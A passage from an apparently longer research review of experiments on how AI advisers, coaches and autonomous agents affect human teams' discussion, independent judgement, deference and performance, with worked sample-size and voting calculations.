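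Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, came closer to a team experiment, with 81 groups of three people. The players traded coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to each of them. On each turn one player proposed a trade, and the other two privately accepted or declined it. Every group played three games, in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same language model:

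| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Recommended a move | Commented on the player's draft | Chose and made the move |
| What the player could still do | Accept, change or ignore it | Keep or change the draft | Read the AI's reasons |
| Share of offers made with its help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Gain over groups without AI | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.084 |
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |

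The gain is measured as a fraction of the most a group could have earned by trading. Groups without AI, from an earlier study, reached 0.537. The delegate's gain looks sizeable but was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). Of the players, 21% wanted no AI.

How often players kept their own ideas depended a lot on whether they or the AI went first. Of the players who asked the adviser to recommend an offer, 71% submitted it unchanged. When players wrote a draft before hearing from the coach, only 31% changed their offer afterwards. When deciding whether to accept someone else's trade, they kept their first answer 96% of the time. This supports the earlier point about first framing, although time pressure probably contributed. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond, which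 left little time to rethink a draft.

With the delegate, players could not object to a move once they had handed over the turn. This may have benefited the groups, because overruling an AI only helps when the person has a better idea, and the model was a better trader than the players. Trades that players proposed with its help produced more joint value than those they proposed alone, and players who edited its recommendations made trades smaller more often than larger.

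The delegate may also have influenced people who weren't using it. Offers that players wrote by themselves were worth more in the delegate games than in the other two. These players might have learned from the AI's bolder offers. Zhu and colleagues also consider that the better bargainers may have preferred to play unaided when the only help available was a delegate.

The experiment varied the AI's authority in groups of people, but it reveals little about discussion. Players could exchange offers and reasons but not chat freely, and nobody knew which moves came from an AI. They were also bargaining for their own gain rather than working on a shared task. Each AI worked privately for one player, and only on turns when that player wanted it, so even the adviser had less initiative than an AI that can interrupt a team's conversation.

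None of these three experiments let several people talk freely while varying only the AI's autonomy, so none could measure how autonomy affects both information flow and challenge. The cockpit studies did measure talk, and they suggest that the degree and kind of automation can affect it. But they mostly did not count challenges, and their automation did not take part in the crew's discussion.

### How many teams a good test would need

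An experiment can make the right comparison and still miss the answer if it has too few teams. Teams differ a good deal anyway, since some are chatty and others are quiet, and a small difference between conditions is easily lost in that variation. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups of teams, the number needed in each is roughly

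n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the conditions, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 teams in each condition, and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 63. A correction for small samples adds roughly one team to each figure.

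| Teams in each condition | Smallest difference with 80% power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.6 | Maclsaac |
| 12 | 1.2 | Bowers and colleagues, if the crews divided evenly |
| 16 | 1.0 | The mountain-rescue experiment |
| 64 | 0.5 | – |

One standard deviation is a large difference. The average team in the more talkative condition talks more than 84% of the teams in the other. For half a standard deviation, the figure is 69%, which would still matter in a hospital or an airline. An experiment with 16 teams in each condition would usually miss a difference that small.

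Objections are harder to study than talk because there are fewer of them. Suppose teams raise an average of two objections per session, at random moments. The standard deviation would then be the square root of two, or about 1.4. With 16 teams in each condition, researchers could reliably detect a fall only if the average dropped to about 0.6 or lower. With 64 teams in each condition, they could detect a fall to about 1.3.

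Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With seven copilots in each condition, a difference must be about 1.2 standard deviations to be statistically significant. In Maclsaac's experiment, copilots' suggestions fell by about 1.4 standard deviations. The true effect could be much smaller, because a moderate effect would have reached significance only if chance had inflated the measured difference. Maclsaac's tests also treated the 28 pilots as independent, although what one crew member says depends on the other.

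A test comparing no AI, an AI that answers when asked, and an AI that also speaks unasked would need about 192 teams of three, or 576 people. Adding a fourth condition, in which the AI can also act without approval, would bring that to 256 teams and 768 people. This is expensive but possible, since the experiment on AI facilitators in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* had 281 groups of five.

Thornton's method, in which every team works under both conditions, would need far fewer teams. It compares each team with itself, so it matters less that some teams naturally talk more than others. If the correlation between a team's talk in one session and the next is 0.5, about 34 teams in total would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, compared with 128 if each team worked under only one condition.

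If the same team works with an AI at several levels of autonomy, its members may carry habits from one session into the next. After working with an AI that makes the decisions, they may keep waiting for it to decide when it no longer can. Researchers can have half of the teams start with the more autonomous AI, but this doesn't help much if going from more autonomy to less affects people differently from going the other way. Flathmann and colleagues found that people's performance differed depending on whether an AI's influence rose or fell. It would be safer to use each team only once, although this requires more teams.

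## Do team members keep judging for themselves, and do colleagues help?

A team that talks less after an AI joins can still catch the AI's mistakes if its members keep judging for themselves. Most experiments on whether people do this pair one person with one AI, and only a few show whether a second or third person makes a difference.

### Experts who took their agent's side

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent keep the decisions that matter, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), the paper that Anthropic’s article summarises. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out whether one thing caused another, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative.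 Each spent about an hour on the data with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, and then recommended either expanding the programme or ending it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions about method that participants faced, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and another was whether to count all farms equally or give more weight to those that produce more. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then argued honestly for that option, with instructions to switch if the data clearly supported the other one. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

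Participants went with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So on average, 86% chose an option when their agent favoured it, and 14% chose it when their agent favoured the alternative. Only the coin flip that decided which option the agent favoured can explain this gap of 72 percentage points.

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), a German account of the trial, reports that when the agent argued against a side participants had already taken, 60% switched. In 77% of the decisions, however, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, when an independent judgement might still have formed. In 39% of the decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

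Participants' own accounts left out much of this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. People's ratings of the talking agent Lisa's influence may also be incomplete for this reason.

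Participants who repeated the agent's argument may have weighed it and found it convincing, or they may have just gone along with it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open how many did each. But a coin flip decided which case participants heard, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Even careful participants were therefore judging mostly on one side's arguments unless they came up with the other side's themselves.

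Neither option was wrong, so this isn't overreliance in the usual sense, but the team does lose the value of a second opinion. Suppose three colleagues analyse the same data separately, each with an agent that favours the same option. If each follows the agent 86% of the time, all three will choose the same option about 64% of the time, compared with 25% if each chose at random. They would probably take their agreement as confirmation. Shared leanings like this are realistic, since an agent with no assigned preference made the same five choices in 91% of runs.

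The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, and the effect was not statistically significant. However, in an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips about method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent may therefore influence a conclusion more through the steps leading up to it than by arguing for it.

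All 50 participants had an agent with the same freedom to speak, so the trial measured the effect of what the agent favoured, not of its presence or autonomy. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, which an ordinary agent might do less consistently. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. People who know a field well may start with firmer views.

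### Fewer people who say "I don't know"

Admitting ignorance is useful in a team because someone else can then look up the answer. If an engineer passes on an AI's guess instead of saying "I don't know whether the well at site B is deep enough", the others will think the question is settled.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could see an AI's answer, and the researchers had picked questions that their model nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

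The table gives the share of questions on which people declined to answer.

| Experiment | AI's answer appeared | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | On request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

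In the groups with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without the AI and only 9.2% with it. Some people with the AI must therefore have given up a correct answer or never tried to find one, rather than just filling in answers they would otherwise have left blank. In the fourth experiment, the share of questions that people got wrong rose from about 38% to 92% with the AI. People also felt surer with it. In the second experiment, which measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the average rose from 30 to 76.

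This is much more deference than earlier research on advice would suggest. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's opinion, even when moving further would make them more accurate.

People who could lose 10 cents asked the AI for fewer answers (4.5 out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and got more questions right, though still fewer than people without an AI. This suggests that they could still judge for themselves to some extent, and did so more when mistakes cost them money. The sum was small, and a doctor or pilot, whose mistakes can do serious harm, might be more careful.

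The third and fourth experiments come close to testing the effect of AI initiative, since they differed mainly in whether the AI's answer appeared on request or automatically. People rarely declined to answer, and the rate was about the same in both. But when people in the third experiment could ask for the AI's answer, they did so for most questions and almost never declined, so showing it automatically could hardly have made declining rarer. The researchers also ran the two experiments separately and did not randomly assign people between them.

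Participants worked alone and had no feedback showing that the AI was bad at film trivia. Following it may have been sensible, since language models answer many factual questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues don't know whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much, or how much that would matter.

### Less effort with a better AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job (summarised in HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*). Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, and told them which they had.

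Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate made better decisions than those whose AI was 85% accurate. They spent longer on each application, delegated less, tended not to pick the AI's candidate automatically, and learned where the AI went wrong.

Working less hard with a better AI is partly rational. If the accuracy figures apply to each résumé, the 99% accurate AI makes fewer than one mistake in 44 résumés, so checking them all would be mostly wasted effort. The 85% accurate AI makes six or seven. Recruiters using that AI seem to have relaxed too much, because those using a less accurate one got better results. The experiment did not vary the AI's autonomy, since every AI only gave recommendations, and each recruiter decided alone.

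### A second person at the controls

A colleague ought to catch some of what one person misses, and cockpit researchers have tested whether that happens.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured the size of the problem for one person. Eighty students kept a moving target centred on a screen while also watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

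| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Missed, of the six events that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | – |

The aid improved performance overall but made students far worse at noticing what it left out. They also followed most of its wrong instructions, although a gauge or the map contradicted it. They apparently didn't check the gauges or the map. Too much faith in the aid can't easily explain these errors, because on average students thought it was about 81% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable.

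Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using automated aids. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid had not announced and to follow an instruction that contradicted other information.

The solo students missed about 41% of the unannounced events, so two people watching independently should both have missed the same event only about 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41). A small experiment could overlook a slight benefit from a second person, but probably not one that large. The two crew members must therefore have tended to miss the same events. Each may have assumed that the other was watching the gauges, or both may have waited for the aid to tell them.

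Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of events they missed. This may be because an instruction gives people something to check, while nothing reminds them to check when the aid gives no alert. The clinic team could likewise learn to question every claim the AI makes and still overlook a flood risk it never mentioned.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and both teams and individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. This is consistent with the crew experiment, where training reduced one kind of error but didn't eliminate it. According to the review, much of the problem is that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and practice alone doesn't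 fix this.

The crew experiment varied the number of people but not the machine's autonomy. Its aids also worked with gauge readings, which both people could see. A colleague who has information the other lacks, as in a hidden profile, is more likely to notice an error than one who looks at the same screen.

### When it makes sense to follow the AI

So far, following the AI has mostly looked like a failing, but one could object that people should defer to a better judge. Someone who is right 70% of the time will make fewer mistakes by adopting the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time, and patients reasonably trust good doctors for the same reason.

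Suppose the doctor, the engineer and the logistics officer each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently of each other, and the majority decides. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for each person alone.

If all three instead adopt the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, the team is right 80% of the time. Average accuracy rises slightly, but the team now makes all of the AI's mistakes. If the AI's errors are also independent of the people's, the switch greatly changes which decisions the team gets wrong. In 100 decisions, the team corrects about 17 that the majority would have got wrong and gets wrong about 16 that the majority would have got right.

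The result also depends on how many members follow the AI while the rest keep judging for themselves.

| Members who adopt the AI's answer | Team is right | Team is right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| One | 82.6% | 49% |
| Two | 80% | 0% |
| Three | 80% | 0% |

The team does best when only one of its three members follows the AI. If two follow it, their votes decide the result regardless of the third member's independent view. Yet each member would be right more often by following the AI, so choices that are reasonable individually can leave the team worse off.

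The team could do better still by following the AI unless all three members had independently reached the opposite answer. It would then be right 84.7% of the time and avoid about a third of the AI's mistakes. The gain shrinks if the AI tends to fail on questions that people also find hard. If each member is right only 50% of the time when the AI is wrong, the team would be right 81.3% of the time under the same rule.

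The case for deferring to the AI gets stronger as it improves. With the same independent members, once the AI is right more than about 84% of the time, the team does better if everyone follows it than if only one member does. Above about 93%, the AI is more likely to be right than all three members when they unanimously disagree with it, so voting is a poor way to correct it. But a colleague who can show which fact the AI misread gives the team a reason to overrule it that doesn't depend on anyone's average accuracy.

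Whether reliance is justified therefore depends on what people could know when they decided. Always following an AI that is right 80% of the time is a reasonable habit, but it still leads to a mistake one time in five. Some of that overreliance is unavoidable because nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the good ones. The film viewers were arguably in this position when they had no memory of the detail in question, but Skitka's students had an accurate gauge in front of them and followed the aid anyway.

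The practitioners who used Claude Code fit neither description. Both options were defensible, so deferring to the agent did not make them less accurate, and an analyst with no preference loses little by adopting the agent's. The harm comes when a manager or colleague treats the analyst's signature as a separate judgement.

### Agreement and dissent among several AIs

If people follow one AI too readily, a second opinion from another AI might make them reconsider. In Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), 348 people recruited online used short profiles to predict things such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether two speed daters would want to meet again. Each person made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer. Every AI was right 70% of the time.

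People were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one, but five brought no further gain. When the AIs largely agreed, people followed their advice even when it was wrong. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement among the AIs confused people and left them worse at telling which advice to use.

If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three advisers. Two things may have prevented people from getting that benefit. They had to weigh up five explanations instead of counting votes, and the AIs weren't fully independent, since the researchers had trained them on the same data. Such advisers can make the same mistake, which makes their agreement look more convincing than it should.

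The evidence on agreement is weaker than the evidence on the number of advisers, because the researchers chose how many AIs each person saw but not whether those AIs agreed. Agreement depended on what the AIs predicted for each profile, and the profiles on which they all agreed may have differed in other ways from those on which they disagreed. Participants also worked alone, and the dissenter was always an AI. A human colleague who disagreed might have a greater effect, or might not speak up.

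### When people and AIs have to settle on the same words

Chen, Liu and colleagues' *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studies the opposite arrangement, with many people and several AIs in one group. In each of 40 rounds, group members formed random pairs, and both partners wrote a description of the same abstract shape. Each then saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers varied the share of members who were AI agents and measured consensus by the average similarity of everyone's descriptions in the last round.

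Consensus was 8% stronger in groups with 12.5% AI agents than in groups of people only, and the agents tended to adopt people's way of describing the shape, though there were only three of them. Consensus was 23% weaker when agents made up a third of the group and 15% weaker when they made up half. At 75% it was strong again, but the groups described the shape the agents' way. Groups led by people settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups led by agents used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

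People at first resisted descriptions from partners they took to be AI, but gradually gave in as the agents' wording became the group's norm. The agents had a head start because their first descriptions were similar, while people's varied much more. The agents also changed their wording less in the early rounds. Three people with different ideas can therefore be at a disadvantage against a few AIs that all have the same one.

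This matters for whether colleagues help, because a person who has resisted the AI may still conform once other people have adopted its words. The evidence for that is indirect, however, because the game rewarded people for matching their partner and no description of the shape was right or wrong. Adopting a word is also very different from accepting a diagnosis.

The share of AI agents in a group measures their presence, not their autonomy. Chen and colleagues varied the agents' manner in groups where a third of the members were AI. Agents told to stick to their own wording weakened the consensus by a further 10% but had more influence over the ideas in it. Agents told to adopt their partners' wording had less influence and did not significantly change how far the group agreed. This supports the view that an AI's manner can matter even when its autonomy stays the same.

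### Teams that knew when to switch

The most encouraging results come from *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. Each team had up to three people and picked two AI agents from a pool of 16. In one part of each game, the people discussed a question and agreed on an answer before seeing any AI output. They then read both AIs' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer together.

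The teams' first answers were correct 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59%, and always picking the better of the two answers would have given 78%. When their first answer was correct, the teams switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. They used their AIs much better than the film viewers, many of whom gave up correct answers.

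Teams relied heavily on whether the AIs agreed. When both gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one AI was right. Agreement was usually a good guide, but when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time, several times as often as usual.

An AI's agreement also made teams less willing to reconsider wrong answers they had reached themselves. When one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this.

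Players got better at using the AIs over the rounds. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75%. Unlike the film viewers, the players could see how often each AI was wrong and stood to lose points.

It's not clear how much of this success came from having colleagues. The players were also experts, had committed to an answer first and could compare two AIs. Every team had these advantages, and no one played alone for comparison. The experiment compares the same team before and after seeing the AIs' advice. Gor and colleagues recorded the team's first answer but not each player's, so a player might have deferred to a teammate before the AIs' answers appeared.

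The other part of the game gave the AIs real autonomy. As the moderator read out a question, any player or AI could buzz in and answer at once, without anyone's approval. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut the whole team out of the question. The people could respond by muting an AI for the rest of the game, which removed its authority to answer but still let it give advice in the discussion rounds.

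In one game, a question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI buzzed in and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost the benefit of the AIs' correct answers. Nearly three-quarters of the decisions to mute came later than the best moment, though that moment is clear only in hindsight. These teams kept judging for themselves when a machine could act for them, but they saw every wrong answer within seconds and lost points for it. A relief agency that lets an AI book trucks may not find out for weeks that the AI chose the wrong road.

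## Does less discussion make the team's work worse?

If an AI makes the clinic team talk less, the effect on the team's work depends on what people would have said. Some talk catches mistakes. In the earlier voting example, the majority of three people was right more often than any one of them. A discussion can do better than a vote, because one person with the decisive fact can change the others' minds. Discussion can also add options, for example when an objection to site B's water supply leads someone to suggest a third site.

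A lot of talk at work is routine coordination, such as finding a time to meet, asking for figures and repeating things for whoever missed them. An AI can take over some of this. In the pilot-selection experiment by Zercher and colleagues, teams without a chatbot brought up half as many private facts as teams whose chatbot had all the facts.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) gives another reason to regard some talk as overhead. People have limited attention, and in a team they use part of it to build rapport, encourage each other and repair quarrels, none of which an AI partner needs. But Ju and Aral also point out that social talk builds trust and makes people feel safe enough to admit errors and suggest untested ideas. It may also make them more willing to object later.

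The two arguments conflict most over who checks the AI. The team may lose little when the logistics officer gets a figure from the AI instead of from the engineer, but the AI can't independently check its own figure. A team that stops checking such figures saves a few minutes but may not notice anything wrong for months.

### One person with an AI, or two people without one

The largest test with working professionals, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that an AI can replace much of what a colleague contributes. In one-day online workshops in 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone worked on a real problem for their own business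 unit, and experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

In the table, quality and positive emotion are in standard deviations above people working alone without AI.

| | Quality | Proposals in the top tenth | Average length | Rise in positive emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% | 381 words | 0 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% | 412 words | 0.27 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% | 886 words | 0.46 |
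| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% | 925 words | 0.64 |

Individuals with AI matched pairs without it. The benefits of a colleague and an AI also seem to overlap. If they were entirely separate, a pair with an AI should have gained about 0.61 (0.24 from the colleague plus 0.37 from the AI), but it gained only 0.39. One person with an AI avoids two problems that executives had complained about before the experiment: it was hard to find a time when both departments could meet, and cultural divides between them could lower the quality of the work.

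A colleague may still help to produce exceptional work. Pairs with AI were about twice as likely as individuals with AI to write a proposal in the top 10%, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

AI users also seemed worse at judging their own ideas. Every person or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI, whether alone or in pairs. Choosing at random would have given 20%. The gap between the best and worst ideas was about the same in every condition, so the AI users' ideas weren't simply harder to tell apart. But their ideas were better to begin with, so the ones they chose were still better on average.

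Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that an AI tends to affirm what people propose, while human teammates bring friction and dissent. People may also find it harder to judge ideas they didn't fully work out themselves. Pairs with AI chose no better than individuals with AI, which is unexpected if friction between colleagues helps. Perhaps the pairs argued less once they had a chatbot.

The researchers transcribed the pairs' conversations but report no measure of how much partners talked or how often they disagreed, so we can't tell whether pairs with AI argued less. On collaboration, they report the quality and balance of the proposals and how people felt. Pairs without AI tended to submit either clearly technical or clearly commercial proposals, probably depending on which partner had more influence, while pairs with AI submitted more balanced ones. That may be because the quieter partner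 got a fairer hearing, or because the chatbot wrote something balanced that neither partner questioned. In many of the final proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI.

The emotion ratings are just as ambiguous. People with AI reported more enthusiasm and less frustration, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that less friction isn't always good, because some disagreement leads to better ideas. Most partners also hardly knew each other, so they may have talked differently from an established team.

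The experiment compared work with and without AI, not levels of autonomy. The chatbot had no authority to make decisions, and it had little initiative because it replied to people's prompts.

### More advertisements, and more alike

At Procter & Gamble, each pair that used AI still had two people. Ju and Aral tested what happens when AI replaces one of them. They gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could send messages, rewrite the text and choose or generate images without asking, and the software prompted it every ten seconds to decide whether to act. Only a person could submit an advertisement. The agent therefore had wide initiative and some decision authority, but these were the same for everyone who worked with it, so the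 experiment compared AI partners with human ones rather than different levels of AI autonomy.

The participants made 11,024 advertisements. People working with an AI produced 50% more each than people in human pairs, or roughly six compared with four. A human pair therefore made about eight in the time that one person with an AI made six. Replacing a colleague with an AI raises total output only if that colleague has something else useful to do.

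People who rated the advertisements preferred the text from human-AI pairs and the images from all-human pairs. When Ju and Aral ran a sample of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two types of pair performed about equally well.

People paired with an AI sent 56% more messages than people paired with a human, and more of these were suggestions, instructions and plans. They made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. The share of messages about social or emotional matters was 23% higher in human pairs, but people paired with an AI probably still sent more of these messages each, because they wrote so many more overall.

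Social talk may be useful between people but wasted effort with an AI. In human pairs, people who devoted a larger share of their messages to social talk tended to produce more advertisements. With an AI partner, social talk was barely related to the number of advertisements but was associated with lower ratings. However, Ju and Aral did not tell participants how to talk, and people who enjoyed the work may have both chatted more and worked faster.

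Human-AI pairs also made advertisements that were more alike. Ju and Aral used software to compare the meanings of the texts, much as in the mountain-rescue experiment, and found that advertisements by human pairs were further from the average for their group. Among people working with an AI, those who left more of the writing to it made advertisements closer to the average.

Similar work is only indirect evidence that people have stopped thinking for themselves. Suppose the same AI offers each of 100 people five headlines, and each person carefully rejects four and improves the fifth. All 100 have used their own judgement, but their headlines will sound alike because one model wrote the first drafts. People can also agree because they are right, as 100 doctors would if they independently diagnosed the same broken leg. Varied work doesn't prove independent thinking either, since people who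 choose at random also produce varied work.

Ju and Aral did not collect each person's own draft or ranking from before the AI contributed, so they could not see what people later gave up.

Similarity can still be a problem for an organisation that wants a range of options. If ten teams submit nearly identical proposals, the manager has little to choose from. At Procter & Gamble, too, proposals written with AI were more similar in meaning, although the gap in quality between people's best and worst ideas did not shrink.

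### Does an AI partner widen the options?

Lai and Beaty's 2026 experiment, *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, compared 68 human pairs with 72 pairs of one person and GPT-4o. The pairs thought of unusual uses for everyday objects and wrote short stories. Pairs with an AI appeared more creative, but most of that advantage came from the AI's wordiness, and their ideas were no more original or varied than those of human pairs. People's own contributions were worse when they worked with an AI, while human partners worked together more effectively over time.

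Another experiment, with 202 students in Germany, had a similar result. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* reports that human pairs were more original than students who worked with ChatGPT or searched the internet. Both experiments compared human partners with AI partners and did not vary the AI's autonomy.

Length might also have raised the scores of the AI users at Procter & Gamble, whose proposals were more than twice as long as those written without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no link between length and score among people without AI. But those people's proposals averaged about 400 words, so this is weak evidence about proposals of 900 words.

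Knowledge may also help explain the difference. A commercial employee who proposes a new razor may know little about the engineering, and an AI can fill that gap as a colleague from research would. Nearly everyone knows enough to think of odd uses for a fork, so an AI's knowledge helps less there. That task benefits from a partner who thinks differently, but people who all use the same model have, in effect, the same partner.

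### Less talk and worse results

In two experiments, teams performed worse after an AI replaced a human member, and some aspect of their interaction also got worse. Neither experiment provides strong evidence that less discussion caused the drop in performance.

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings. Each member controlled one part of its movement and saw only part of the view. Ten teams had three ordinary participants. Another 12 had two ordinary participants and "Alice", which the researchers described as an advanced AI. Alice was actually a human expert, so the limitations of AI can't explain the results, but people's beliefs about Alice or the expert's way of flying could.

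Teams with Alice passed through about as many rings as the all-human teams on the easy course but significantly fewer on the two harder ones. They also spoke less often and for less time. As the task got harder, the all-human teams talked slightly more, while the teams with Alice talked less. Qin and colleagues suggest that reduced communication may have contributed to the poorer performance.

The study's own data count against the idea that teams with Alice did worse because they talked less. Teams couldn't speak in some runs, could use only set command words in others, and could talk freely in the rest. Teams with Alice did significantly worse in all three conditions, including the silent one. Neither kind of team did significantly better when it could talk freely, so losing some talk can't have hurt their performance much.

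Something else must therefore explain most of the gap. People flying with Alice moved their controls much more often, although Alice used its controls about as much as a human member did. They also had wider pupils, a sign of arousal. They may have been trying to compensate for a teammate they thought was doing badly. The researchers tested the all-human teams first and recruited new people for the teams with Alice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

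In the other experiment, reported in *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025), teams of two played a video game in which they had to collect ingredients for a recipe. Kogut described the details in a 2024 interview with Harvard Business Review. The 110 teams played 12 one-minute rounds, and after the sixth round the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams. The AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round when playing alone, compared with 6.4 for people.

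Even so, teams with the AI collected 8% fewer ingredients in the first round after the switch than teams that kept their original members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and had disappeared by the last round. Highly skilled teams did not perform worse. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people bumped into teammates more often and were worse at anticipating each other's moves. In surveys, players described their teams as less sociable and reported less motivation, effort and trust.

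None of these measures tracks how much people talked or argued, and a one-minute race for vegetables gives them little to argue about. The teams mainly lost the ability to predict where a partner would go next. They recovered within six rounds, even though their AI partner couldn't discuss anything. For work like this, practice with the AI may be a good substitute for conversation.

The harm also spread to all-human teams playing beside a team with an AI, which did worse in the first round after the switch. The two teams shared a screen and had to keep out of each other's way. The AI controlled its own character without needing approval, so it had full authority over a narrow job, but that authority was the same in every team with an AI.

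### Which work needs the discussion

Whether discussion is worth the time depends on how often the AI is wrong, how good the team is at catching its mistakes and how much a mistake costs. Call the chance that the AI's proposal is wrong p, the chance that a discussion catches the mistake c, and the loss if nobody catches it L. On average, a discussion then saves

p × c × L

and it is worth having if that is more than the cost of people's time.

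Suppose the three people in the clinic team talk for 20 minutes. That takes an hour of work in total and costs $60. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and discussion catches 40% of its mistakes, talking saves money when a mistake costs more than $3,000 ($60 ÷ (0.05 × 0.40)). These numbers are invented, but they help show which kinds of work can manage with less discussion.

When people can check an answer quickly and easily, a mistake the team misses does little damage. A company can withdraw an advertisement that nobody clicks on, and a programmer can run tests before anyone uses the code. These checks catch mistakes that a colleague would have pointed out, so the team can talk less with little harm to its work. Ju and Aral warn that their findings may apply less to decisions where errors do serious damage and can't be undone.

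A team choosing a clinic site may not find out for a year that it chose badly, and by then it has built the clinic. Before it builds, its only protection may be a colleague who knows something the AI doesn't. The employees at Procter & Gamble also had to choose among their ideas without knowing which would succeed, and this was the one step at which AI users did worse. That is the best sign in these experiments that losing a colleague's criticism makes the work worse, though nobody measured the criticism.

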